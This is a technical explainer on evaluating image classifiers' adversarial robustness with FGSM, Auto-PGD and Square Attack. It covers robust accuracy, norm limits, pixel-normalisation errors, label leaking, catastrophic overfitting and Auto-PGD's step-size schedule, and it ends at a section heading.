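# Measuring adversarial robustness with FGSM, Auto-PGD and Square Attack

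## Defining robust accuracy and the limits on the attack

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone has deliberately altered its inputs. Most of the research concerns image classification. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) credits Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing that a very small change to a picture can switch the label a neural network gives it. The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly both before and after an attacker changes each one within a fixed limit.

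Evaluators obtain this number by running attacks such as FGSM, Auto-PGD and Square Attack against the model. FGSM (the fast gradient sign method) takes a single step along the model's gradient. Auto-PGD takes many steps and sets their size automatically. Square Attack tries random square-shaped changes and needs no gradient. These attacks often produce different accuracies for the same model, and a weak or badly configured attack makes a model look more robust than it is.

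### The classifier, its loss and its gradient

An image classifier maps pixel values to class scores. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a network receives 3,072 numbers per image, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. The network returns ten raw scores, called logits, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), without changing their order.

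A loss is a number that measures how badly the network's scores fit the correct label y. The most common choice is cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives the correct class. It is close to 0 when p_y is near 1 and grows without limit as p_y approaches 0. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, whereas an attacker raises it by changing the image while the weights stay fixed.

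The attacker uses the input gradient to decide which way to adjust each colour value. The gradient is a list of 3,072 derivatives, one for each colour value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Backpropagation, which also supplies gradients during training, computes the whole list efficiently. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) built FGSM on this efficiency.

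An evaluation has to check the predicted label itself, because the loss is only a guide to whether that label is wrong. With ten classes, a cross-entropy above log 10 (about 2.30) guarantees a wrong label, because the correct class has less than a tenth of the probability and some other class must have more. Below log 2 (about 0.69), the label must be right. Between those values, it can be right or wrong.

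### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

Take an image x with correct label y that the model classifies correctly. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, call a changed image x′ adversarial when it meets three conditions at once:

- the class with the highest score at x′ is not y;
- the distance between x and x′ is at most ε;
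- every colour value of x′ lies in the valid range, [0, 1].

The images within distance ε of x form a ball around x, called the ε-ball, and the allowed images are those in the ball whose pixel values are in the valid range. The range condition is easy to forget in code. A program that lets a colour value exceed its maximum will count "adversarial examples" that no image file could hold. The attack succeeds if the model gives an allowed image any wrong label. Some attacks, called targeted attacks, steer towards one chosen wrong class at a time, but in a robust accuracy measurement this is just a way of organising the search for any misclassified image.

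Distance needs a norm, a rule for turning 3,072 separate changes into one size. The l∞ norm takes the largest single change:

‖x′ − x‖∞ = maxᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|

The l2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length:

‖x′ − x‖₂ = √( Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² )

The standard l∞ limit on CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255. Image files store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so the attacker may change all 3,072 values in an image at once, each by up to 8 levels. The standard l2 limit on the same images is 0.5. An l2 change of that size moves each value by only about 2.3 levels if it is spread evenly over the image, but it can move a single value by 127 levels if it is concentrated there. An l∞ change that uses all 8 levels everywhere has an l2 length of about 1.74. Each limit therefore allows changes that the other forbids, and robust accuracy in one norm cannot substitute for robust accuracy in the other.

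Both norms are rough proxies for what a person would notice, and Carlini and Wagner say that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly. They are still useful because they make a claim of robustness testable. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, accept that norm limits match real attackers poorly, but argue that a defence's claims often cannot be proved wrong without a precise threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change.

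### True robust accuracy is a minimum over every allowed change

Write S(x) for the set of all valid images within ε of x, and C(x′) for the label the model gives to x′. For n test images, true robust accuracy is

R = (1/n) Σᵢ min over x′ in S(xᵢ) of 1[C(x′) = yᵢ]

The bracket equals 1 when the label is correct and 0 otherwise, so an image adds to the total only if the model labels every member of S(xᵢ) correctly. Because S(xᵢ) includes the unchanged image, an image that the model already gets wrong counts as a failure without any attack. R therefore cannot exceed clean accuracy, which is the accuracy on unchanged images.

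Nobody can compute this minimum by checking every allowed image. At 8/255 each colour value has up to 17 possible levels, which gives about 17³⁰⁷², or 10³⁷⁸⁰, candidate images around one CIFAR-10 photograph. Random sampling helps very little, because the minimum depends on the worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing that failure.

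A program can instead analyze the network's structure, without listing images. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) did this for networks built from ReLUs, units that pass a positive value through unchanged and replace a negative one with 0. Once the program has fixed which units are on and which are off, the network is linear and standard methods can settle the question. But n units have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, and Katz and colleagues proved the general problem NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. Their method often avoids most of the patterns, and they used it to prove useful properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, which are far smaller than image classifiers.

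Tools have improved a great deal since then, but the obstacle remains. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), verifying networks with more than a few million neurons is still a challenge. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) argues that the problem stays hard even when a little random noise is added to the weights, which suggests that the hard cases are not merely contrived.

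### An attack gives an upper bound

An attack replaces the full set S(xᵢ) with the much smaller set of images it tries. If those images all respect the limits, the minimum over them cannot be lower than the minimum over S(xᵢ), so measured robust accuracy is at least as high as true robust accuracy.

A successful attack produces a specific image, so anyone can confirm the model's failure by measuring the change to the image and running the model once. If the attack fails, either no adversarial example exists or the search missed it, and the attack's output does not show which. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) similarly note in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that nobody can be certain a given attack has found the worst case.

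Mądry and colleagues used adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples generated during training, to produce a CIFAR-10 model. Croce and Hein later ran several attacks on it using all 10,000 test images and an l∞ limit of 8/255. Its accuracy was 87.14% on clean images, 53.10% under Square Attack and 44.28% under a targeted form of Auto-PGD.

Both of the lower figures are valid upper bounds on the same unknown quantity. The model did not become less robust between the two runs. Auto-PGD broke at least 882 images that Square Attack had left standing, and someone who had run only Square Attack would have overstated the model's robustness by almost nine percentage points or more. Even 44.28% is too high: when Croce and Hein counted an image as lost if any of their four attacks broke it, the figure fell to 44.04%, so 24 more images had adversarial examples that targeted Auto-PGD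 did not find. The true value could be lower again. (The model is useful as an example because so many people have attacked it. It is no longer near the front: the ten models that *Auto-ART* (2026) takes from a public leaderboard at the same limit range from 43.21% to 70.69%.)

Attacks give an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and certification adds a lower bound by proving for individual test images that no allowed change alters the label. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network whose bounds at 8/255 are close, with 35.84% certified accuracy and 36.69% accuracy under attack. Its adversarially trained teacher kept 41.99% accuracy under attack but had about 0% certified accuracy, with their verifier settling none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

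For most strong models, then, the attack figure is the only informative one available.

### What to fix before running an attack

An upper bound on robust accuracy means little unless the reader knows the conditions under which it was measured. The evaluator needs to fix these conditions in advance: the norm, ε, the scale of the pixel values, the test images, the attacker's knowledge, and whether the model is deterministic.

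It is easiest to take the norm and ε from an established benchmark. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust models, uses 8/255 for l∞ and 0.5 for l2 on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 for l∞ on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. These limits come from earlier work and are small enough that the true label should stay the same. Choosing ε after seeing the results is risky, because the ranking of the models can depend on it. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) compared 16 defences under 15 attacks and found that the relative robustness of two defences could change with the limit. Small differences in ε are also worth reporting. Some papers round 8/255 to 0.031, which is 7.9 levels instead of 8, and Croce and Hein list the models tested at 0.031 separately.

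Robust accuracy is noisier when measured on fewer test images. Near 44%, the standard error is about 0.5 percentage points on 10,000 images and about 1.6 on 1,000, so a subset cannot distinguish two models with similar robust accuracy unless both are tested on the same images. The denominator should be all the test images. Some papers instead report the attack's success rate on only the images that the model classified correctly before the attack. For the Mądry model under targeted Auto-PGD, that rate is 49.2%. Subtracting it from 100% gives 50.8%, well above the robust accuracy of 44.28%.

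The attacker's knowledge decides which attacks are fair. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists what a defender might reveal or withhold: the architecture and weights, the training algorithm and data, any randomness at test time, and whether outsiders may submit inputs and see some form of output. In practice evaluators distinguish these kinds of access:

- A white-box attack uses the model's gradients, and so needs the weights. FGSM and Auto-PGD are white-box attacks.
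- A score-based black-box attack submits images and sees only the output scores. Square Attack is one.
- A transfer attack builds adversarial examples on a substitute model and tries them on the target.

Some black-box attacks manage with even less and see only the predicted label.

Mądry and colleagues reported 46% robust accuracy for their CIFAR-10 network against their strongest white-box attack and 64% against black-box and transfer attacks, so a figure could mislead badly if it is reported without the attacker's level of access. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming the attacker has full knowledge, following the principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure when its design is public. An attacker with full knowledge can also ignore the gradients, as Square Attack does, so Square Attack's successes count in a white-box evaluation. They matter most when the white-box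 attacks have failed because of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the gradients don't lead to them.

The definition of R assumes that the model is deterministic. If a network adds random noise at test time, it may label the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so the bracket in the formula no longer has a single value. RobustBench accepts only deterministic models, partly for this reason. Anyone testing a randomised model has to specify how failures are counted, for instance by averaging accuracy over repeated runs.

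### Raw and normalised pixels

Pixel scaling gets a separate warning because the mistake is common, produces no error message and almost always flatters the model. Many networks expect normalised inputs. Before the first layer, the code subtracts a mean μ from each colour value and divides by a standard deviation σ:

u = (x − μ) / σ

If an attack applies the limit ε to the normalised values u, it allows |u′ − u| ≤ ε, which for the raw values x means |x′ − x| ≤ σε. With σ = 0.25, roughly right for CIFAR-10, a limit of 8/255 then lets each raw colour value move by only 2 levels instead of 8. The l2 limit shrinks by the same factor, from 0.5 to 0.125.

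The limit can have a large effect on robust accuracy. Melis and colleagues trained one teacher network for each of two limits, and the networks' accuracy under attack was 72.41% at 2/255 and 41.99% at 8/255. Because these are different networks, the 30-point gap is only a rough guide to how much changing the limit would affect a single model.

Normalisation also changes the valid range. With μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.25, raw values from 0 to 1 become normalised values from −2 to 2. Code that still clips to [0, 1] turns everything darker than the mean into mid-grey and may exclude the original image from the allowed set.

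The limits in older papers also depend on how the inputs were scaled. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.007 in their best-known demonstration, which they explained was one level of an 8-bit image after their network's conversion to real numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, one level is 0.0039. They also used ε = 0.1 on a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so that figure is not comparable with a limit of 0.1 on raw pixels.

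The simplest remedy is to make normalisation the first step inside the model, so that the attack receives and returns raw values between 0 and 1 and the gradient passes through the conversion. If that is impossible, the code has to divide ε by σ separately for each colour channel and convert the ends of the valid range as well. Either fix is worth checking by converting the finished adversarial examples back to raw pixels and measuring the largest change. FGSM at 8/255 should move most values by the full 8 levels, and if none moves by more than about 2, the limit was applied on the wrong scale.

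## Running FGSM as a first check

FGSM takes the least compute of any gradient attack. It needs one gradient per image and one more run of the model to check whether the label has changed. The method assumes that the loss changes linearly from the original image to the edge of the ε-ball. It finds the worst allowed change if that assumption holds, but it can step over an adversarial example if the loss curves.

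### Deriving the step

Let L(x) be the loss at image x with its correct label, and let g be the input gradient there. For a small change δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ

The l∞ limit lets each δᵢ take any value from −ε to ε, whatever the other values do, so the attacker can maximise the sum one term at a time. The best δᵢ is ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative:

δ = ε · sign(g)

Under the approximation, the loss then rises by ε Σᵢ |gᵢ|. The step uses only the sign of each derivative, so a colour value with a tiny derivative moves as far as one with a large derivative. The code then clips every value to the range from 0 to 1. The step remains optimal under the approximation because each value still moves as far in its best direction as ε and this range allow.

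Goodfellow and colleagues used this sum to explain why changes too small to see can greatly alter a model's output. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the sign step shifts the output by εmn. That shift grows with the number of inputs, even though no input moves by more than ε. The effects of random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights have equal size, random signs typically shift the output by only εm√n, so for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the sign step shifts it about 55 times as far.

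Under an l2 limit, the step is ε · g/‖g‖₂ instead. This limit caps the total length of the perturbation, so the attacker increases the loss most by making larger changes where the derivatives are large.

### A linear model, where FGSM is exact

Consider a model with four inputs that picks class A when its score is positive and class B when its score is negative. Its weights are (0.5, −0.3, 0.2, −0.1), the score on the current input is 0.25, the correct class is A, and ε is 0.3. The loss rises as the score falls, so FGSM lowers the inputs with positive weights and raises the others. (Suppose that no input is close enough to the end of its range for clipping to matter.)

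| Weight | Change to the input | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.15 |
| −0.3 | +0.3 | −0.09 |
| 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.06 |
| −0.1 | +0.3 | −0.03 |

The score falls by 0.3 × 1.1 = 0.33, to −0.08, and the label flips to B. No other change within the limit lowers the score further, so a failed FGSM attack on this model would prove robustness. At ε = 0.2, for example, the score can fall by at most 0.22, to 0.03, so no attack within that limit can flip the label.

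Goodfellow and colleagues ran the same experiment on real data. They trained a logistic regression, a linear two-class model, to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a collection of small grey-scale images of handwritten digits. The model's error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% on FGSM examples at ε = 0.25. This ε is far larger than the usual limit for photographs, but MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read them after such a change.

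With more than two classes, a single FGSM step is no longer guaranteed to be the best attack, even on a linear model, because the gradient combines the directions towards several wrong classes. For a linear model, an attacker can still find the best step by trying a separate sign step for each wrong class, which means nine steps for ten classes.

### A curved margin, where FGSM misses

Now take a model whose output curves as the image changes. Consider a single direction of change and measure δ in units of ε, so that the allowed values run from −1 to 1. Suppose that the margin, the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, is

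1 − 8δ + 8δ²

The predicted label is correct while the margin is positive. At the original image the margin is 1 and its slope is −8, so the linear approximation predicts a margin of −7 at δ = 1. FGSM steps directly to δ = 1, where the true margin is 1 again, so the attack fails. The model is wrong between about δ = 0.15 and δ = 0.85, with a margin of −1 at δ = 0.5, so a smaller step in the same direction could have succeeded.

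Real networks behave like this too. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with a variant of FGSM that takes one step towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. An ordinarily trained network kept 27.2% accuracy when each colour value could change by 8 levels and 29.5% when it could change by 16. True robust accuracy cannot rise with ε, because the larger ball contains every image in the smaller one. The network must therefore have misclassified at least 2.3% of the images after the shorter step but classified them correctly after the longer one. When Kurakin and colleagues replaced the single step with many small ones, accuracy fell to 1.8% at 8 levels and 0.7% at 16.

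One precaution is to try several fractions of the step with the same gradient, such as a quarter, a half, three quarters and the whole, and to count the attack as successful if any of them changes the predicted label. Each extra fraction requires one more forward pass but no new gradient. This would have caught the error in the example above. It does not help when the best direction changes along the way, because only an attack that recomputes the gradient can follow that change.

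### The early results and what stronger attacks did to them

Goodfellow and colleagues published FGSM with error rates on MNIST at ε = 0.25. A softmax classifier, a linear model for all ten digits, got 99.9% of the FGSM examples wrong. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its answers. These results are still valid evidence that both models were weak against adversarial examples.

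The defence they proposed has held up less well. They trained a maxout network to minimise an equal mix of its loss on clean images and its loss on FGSM examples, and kept making new examples as the weights changed. The error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Two networks trained on images with random noise of the same size still had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% under FGSM.

One of their results suggested that 17.9% was too low. When they tested the adversarially trained network on FGSM examples built from the original network, the error rate was 19.6%. An attacker who has the trained network's gradients should do at least as well as one who uses another network's, so the white-box attack was missing errors.

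Kurakin and colleagues showed on ImageNet that a network can resist one-step attacks and still fail against iterative ones. They trained an Inception v3 network on one-step adversarial examples. Its accuracy was 77.6% on clean images and 74.5% under one-step attacks of 8 pixel levels, but it fell to 3.0% under an attack that took ten steps of one level each towards the least likely class. An ordinarily trained network scored 1.8% under that attack, only about one percentage point lower. When the ten steps moved away from the true class instead, the adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one, at 23.5% against 26.4%.

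### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues also used FGSM for both training and testing. Their network classified 76.6% of clean images correctly and between 86.2% and 88.7% of FGSM images, depending on ε, so the attack had apparently made the images easier to classify.

They called this label leaking. FGSM computes its pattern of pluses and minuses from the correct label, so a network trained on such patterns can learn to infer the label from them. By their definition, an example's label has leaked if the model classifies the adversarial image correctly when the attack used the true label, but misclassifies it when the attack did not. They re-tested the adversarially trained MNIST network of Goodfellow and colleagues and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3, too few to have been noticed at the time. The effect disappeared when they used iterative attacks, presumably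 because the output of many steps is harder to predict.

The explanation is somewhat disputed. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack did not use the true labels, and argues that it is a natural result of training on one-step examples. It found that the correlation between gradients turned slightly negative over a range of small ε, so a step meant to raise the loss lowered it. Under either explanation, FGSM is a poor test of a network trained on FGSM. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, credits Mądry and colleagues with finding that training on PGD (projected gradient descent, which repeats smaller gradient steps) avoids the problem.

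Kurakin and colleagues recommend computing FGSM from the model's predicted label instead of the true one. This doesn't change robust accuracy. When the model classifies an image correctly, the two labels are the same, so the attack produces the same adversarial image. Misclassified images count as failures either way. A step towards a chosen wrong class or an iterative attack does produce a different image from FGSM's.

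The same counting rule can hide label leaking. It keeps robust accuracy from exceeding clean accuracy, so a leaking model looks very robust. Printing the plain accuracy on FGSM images too, with no condition on the clean prediction, can reveal the leaking. If plain accuracy on those images is above clean accuracy, the FGSM result is not a valid measure of robustness.

### Catastrophic overfitting

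FGSM training can also fail abruptly through catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under FGSM jumps while accuracy under a stronger attack such as PGD collapses, often to zero. The model has overfitted to the attack, and the jump appears on both training and test images. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes CIFAR-10 networks whose accuracy under FGSM approached 100% while their accuracy under PGD dropped to 0% within a single epoch (one pass through the training images).

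Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021) studied one such collapse in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained with FGSM at 8/255, failed around epoch 13. When they resumed training from epoch 12 and tested the network along the way, its accuracy under ten-step PGD fell to zero over about 250 batches, a little more than one epoch. They then tested the collapsed network with shorter FGSM steps. Accuracy was lowest at about 20% of the full step, roughly 1.6 levels, and rose again as the step grew. This is the curved margin from the worked example in a real network. Training had corrected the errors at the end of the step and left, or created, errors closer to the original image.

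The collapse is sensitive to how the training step starts and how long it is. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, who named catastrophic overfitting, compared several versions on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and tested them with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starting points:

- Plain FGSM training, starting from the clean image, gave 85.18% clean accuracy and 0.00% under PGD.
- Starting from a random point in the ε-ball gave 44.01% under PGD, and lengthening the step from 8 to 10 levels raised this to 46.06%.
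- Lengthening the step to 16 levels brought accuracy back to 0.00%.

A random start does not always prevent the collapse. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, plain FGSM training failed around epoch 30 and training with a random start failed around epoch 180, so the random-start run would have looked successful if it had been stopped at epoch 150.

It is less clear why catastrophic overfitting happens than when it happens. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, point to gradients that concentrate in a few colour values. They measure this with a participation ratio, (‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)², which for a CIFAR-10 image is 3,072 if all the derivatives have the same size and 1 if only one is non-zero. The cosine of the angle between the gradient and its sign vector is √(ratio/3,072). At a ratio of 30 the angle is about 84 degrees, so the FGSM step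 is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, and most of the step changes colour values that hardly affect the linear prediction. In their experiments, the ratio dropped sharply just as the networks collapsed.

Their remedy is better evidence of a cause than the timing of the drop. When the gradient is concentrated, the remedy changes colour values with small derivatives by less. This prevented the collapse in their CIFAR-10 runs, but with one setting on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the network still collapsed late in training.

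The CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255 show that clean accuracy reveals little about the problem. They use WRN-28-10, a wide residual network, and AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. RS-FGSM is FGSM training with a random start. N-FGSM uses stronger noise and does not project the result back into the ε-ball.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 84.89% | 0.00% |
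| RS-FGSM | 80.14% | 35.77% |
| N-FGSM | 74.73% | 41.65% |
| Adaptive step (their own method) | 79.81% | 42.43% |

The FGSM-trained network has the best clean accuracy of the four but no measurable robustness. This result depends heavily on the perturbation limit. At 4/255, plain FGSM training kept 61.58% accuracy under AutoAttack, within one percentage point of the best method.

The result also depends on which saved version of the network is tested. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained a smaller network with plain FGSM at the same 8/255 limit and measured 37.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. They kept the version with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images, so a later collapse would not show in the result. Choosing the version with the highest FGSM accuracy would tend to select a collapsed network, because FGSM accuracy jumps when a network collapses.

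### PGD can be too generous as well

An attack stronger than FGSM can still overestimate robustness. Mehouachi and Jabari report 51.31% accuracy for their method under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, but 42.43% under AutoAttack. The difference due to the attacks is probably smaller than this gap of almost nine points, because the two figures seem to come from different training runs. Clean accuracy was 81.67% in one set of results and 79.81% in the other, and RS-FGSM scored 0.00% under PGD but 35.77% under AutoAttack, which would make no sense for a single network.

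They also tested their method under Pan and Yao's protocol, which applies 50-step PGD and AutoAttack to the same networks. Accuracy was 51.97% under PGD and 46.77% under AutoAttack, a gap of 5.2 points.

The size of the gap depends on how the network was trained. In Pan and Yao's own results, it was 2.0 points for a PGD-trained network and 13.1 points for one trained with SSAT, a single-step method. The SSAT network was ahead under PGD, 51.46% to 46.31%, but its larger gap put it behind under AutoAttack, 38.33% to 44.33%.

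### What FGSM is good for

FGSM is an excellent way to find mistakes in evaluation code, because it is fast and the derivation gives a prediction to check against. These tests take a few minutes on a few hundred images:

- With ε set to 0, accuracy should equal clean accuracy exactly.
- At a very small ε, such as a tenth of a level, the loss should rise by about ε Σᵢ |gᵢ|. If it falls by that amount, the code has the wrong sign.
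- At the full ε, FGSM should do much more damage to an ordinarily trained model than random changes of ±ε. If it doesn't, the gradient may not be reaching the image, or the labels may be in the wrong order.
- Two runs should give identical results. If they differ, some random part of the network, such as dropout, is probably still switched on.
- Saving the adversarial images as ordinary 8-bit files without lossy compression and loading them again should change nothing, because a step of 8 whole levels lands on whole levels.

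Kurakin and colleagues found that FGSM gave an ordinary ImageNet network an error rate of about 63% to 69% for perturbation limits from 2 to 32 levels. An undefended model can therefore still classify around a third of the images correctly under FGSM, so a similar result for a defended model is not evidence that the defence works.

FGSM is also useful for training, as long as someone checks for the collapse with a stronger attack. Wong and colleagues' FGSM-trained network reached 46.06% after about 12 minutes of training, while PGD training with the same speed-ups reached 50.69% in 69 minutes. In Pan and Yao's comparison, the best single-step method reached 50.10% under AutoAttack in 2,937 seconds, and the best PGD-trained network reached 50.49% in 7,027 seconds. By then, single-step methods used extra loss terms or better starting points. Plain FGSM training took 1,996 seconds, but its network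 was about 13 points less robust.

An iterative attack, which takes many steps, should leave accuracy no higher than FGSM's single step does within the same perturbation limit. If it leaves accuracy higher, its step size may be wrong, its code may have an error, or the model's gradients may be misleading. Comparing the attacks image by image is more sensitive, because two attacks that leave similar accuracy can break different images. Any image that FGSM breaks and the iterative attack misses is worth inspecting, and it counts as broken in the final accuracy figure whatever the cause.

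Low accuracy under FGSM is enough to reject a claim of robustness, but high accuracy cannot support one. Some networks with almost perfect accuracy under FGSM have had zero accuracy under PGD.

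## Running Auto-PGD and setting its step size

PGD (projected gradient descent) replaces FGSM's single step with many smaller ones and computes a new gradient before each. The evaluator has to choose the step size, and a poor choice can make PGD weaker than FGSM. Auto-PGD removes this choice by starting with a very large step and halving it when progress stalls.

### PGD with a fixed step

Under an l∞ limit, one PGD update is

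x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η · sign(g⁽ᵏ⁾) )

Here g⁽ᵏ⁾ is the input gradient at the current image, η is the step size, and P is the projection, which replaces an image outside the limits with the nearest allowed one. (The word "descent" comes from minimisation. An attacker climbs the loss.)

Under an l∞ limit, projection clips each colour value so that it stays within ε of its original value and between 0 and 1. Suppose a value starts at level 100, ε is 8 levels and η is 2 levels. If its derivative stays positive, the value moves to 102, 104, 106 and 108, then stays there because the projection undoes every further step. Under an l2 limit, the attack instead steps along the gradient scaled to length 1, and the projection shrinks any total change longer than ε.

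PGD can start from the original image or from a random point in the ε-ball. Different starting points can lead to different adversarial examples, so evaluators often add restarts, which are further runs from new random points. An image counts as broken if any run changes its label. If each run independently has a 1% chance of breaking a particular image, five runs have about a 5% chance and 100 runs about a 63% chance.

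### Three weaknesses of the fixed step

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD to correct three weaknesses in PGD.

A fixed step size is one reason PGD can miss the highest loss. Suppose the loss is highest when a colour value is 4 levels above its original, and the value is now 3 levels above it. A step of 2 moves it to 5, the next step moves it back to 3, and it never reaches 4. A step of 1 would reach it, but an attack with small steps can run out of iterations. Crossing the whole ε-ball takes 8 updates with a step size η of ε/4, 20 with ε/10 and 200 with ε/100.

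*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) gives an example of steps that were too small. In earlier tests on tabular cybersecurity data, ten-step PGD was weaker than FGSM, which reviewers found odd. A follow-up experiment kept the ten steps and tried five step sizes from 0.005 to 0.10. PGD grew stronger with each increase and overtook FGSM from about 0.05. Ten steps of 0.01 can move a value by at most 0.10, while FGSM moves it straight to the limit ε, which was 0.30 in one setting. The paper recommends a step size of ε divided by the number of steps, but this is the bare minimum, because PGD then reaches the limit only if the gradient keeps the same sign throughout, with no iterations left for changing direction.

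PGD also does not adapt to its iteration budget, so its first 50 iterations are the same whether 50 or 950 remain. Croce and Hein found that the loss levelled off after a few iterations unless the steps were extremely small, and those small steps gave no better final result. A high iteration count therefore does not show that an attack is strong.

The third weakness is that PGD doesn't adjust to its progress. It keeps the same step size whether the loss is rising steadily or going up and down.

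### The Auto-PGD algorithm

Auto-PGD begins with η = 2ε and then works as follows:

1. Take one projected step from the starting image. Save whichever of the two images has the higher loss as the best so far.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image and take a projected step of size η. Call the result z.
3. Move three quarters of the way from the current image to z, add one quarter of the previous move, and project again.
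4. If the new image has a higher loss than the saved one, save it instead.
5. At certain iterations, called checkpoints, test whether progress has stalled. If it has, halve η and go back to the saved image.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the iterations run out.

As a formula, the third step is

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α(z⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ − x⁽ᵏ⁾) + (1 − α)(x⁽ᵏ⁾ − x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾) ), with α = 0.75

The second term inside the brackets is the new move, and the third is momentum, which carries over part of the previous move. Croce and Hein include momentum because the early steps are large.

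The first step size, 2ε, equals the width of the ε-ball, so under l∞ the step and projection together take every colour value to one edge or the other. For example, with ε = 8 levels and η = 16, the value that started at 100 might now be at 104, with a last move of +2 and a negative derivative. The step takes it to 88, and the projection raises it to 92. Averaging then gives a new value of 104 + 0.75 × (−12) + 0.25 × 2 = 95.5. In this early phase, Auto-PGD is like a series of FGSM attacks that each use a gradient from a new place, softened by the averaging. If it starts from the clean image, its first update produces exactly the FGSM image.

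At each checkpoint, Auto-PGD halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the updates since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

The second condition detects loops that the first misses. If the loss repeatedly rises from 1.0 to 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 and then drops back to 1.0, three of every four updates raise it, but the best value stays at 1.3. A smaller step searches a smaller neighbourhood, so it makes sense to return to the saved image, which is the best one found, and search around it.

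Torchattacks, an open-source library of attacks, counts increases in loss separately for each image, so one image in a batch can keep a large step while another moves to a smaller one. It also stores any misclassified image it finds, separately from the image with the highest loss. An implementation that checks only the highest-loss image can miss successful attacks.

### The schedule for 100 iterations

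Croce and Hein place the checkpoints at fixed fractions of the budget. The first comes at 22% and the second 19 percentage points later. Each following gap is 3 points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6. In symbols, p₀ = 0, p₁ = 0.22 and

pⱼ₊₁ = pⱼ + max(pⱼ − pⱼ₋₁ − 0.03, 0.06)

The table shows this calculation for 100 iterations at ε = 8/255. The last column applies if the attack halves its step at every checkpoint, starting from 16 levels.

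| Checkpoint | Updates since the last one | Rises needed to keep the step | Next step, in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22 | 17 | 8 |
| 41 | 19 | 15 | 4 |
| 57 | 16 | 12 | 2 |
| 70 | 13 | 10 | 1 |
| 80 | 10 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 87 | 7 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 93 | 6 | 5 | 0.125 |
| 99 | 6 | 5 | 0.0625 |

In the first period, at least 17 of the 22 updates have to raise the loss, or the step drops from 16/255 to 8/255. Even 17 rises are not enough in later periods if the second condition holds. An attack that halves at every checkpoint spends more than half of its iterations on steps above 2 levels, and the last checkpoint comes too late to make much difference. (Torchattacks also halves when exactly 75% of the updates raised the loss, so its third period needs 13 rises instead of 12.)

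The checkpoints scale with the total number of iterations. In a 1,000-iteration run, the first checkpoint comes at iteration 220, so stopping that run at iteration 100 gives a different and probably weaker attack than a full 100-iteration run. In very short runs, the checkpoints are so close together that a single unsuccessful update is often enough to halve the step size. With ten iterations, for example, the formula puts them at 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10.

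### Auto-PGD against six fixed-step attacks

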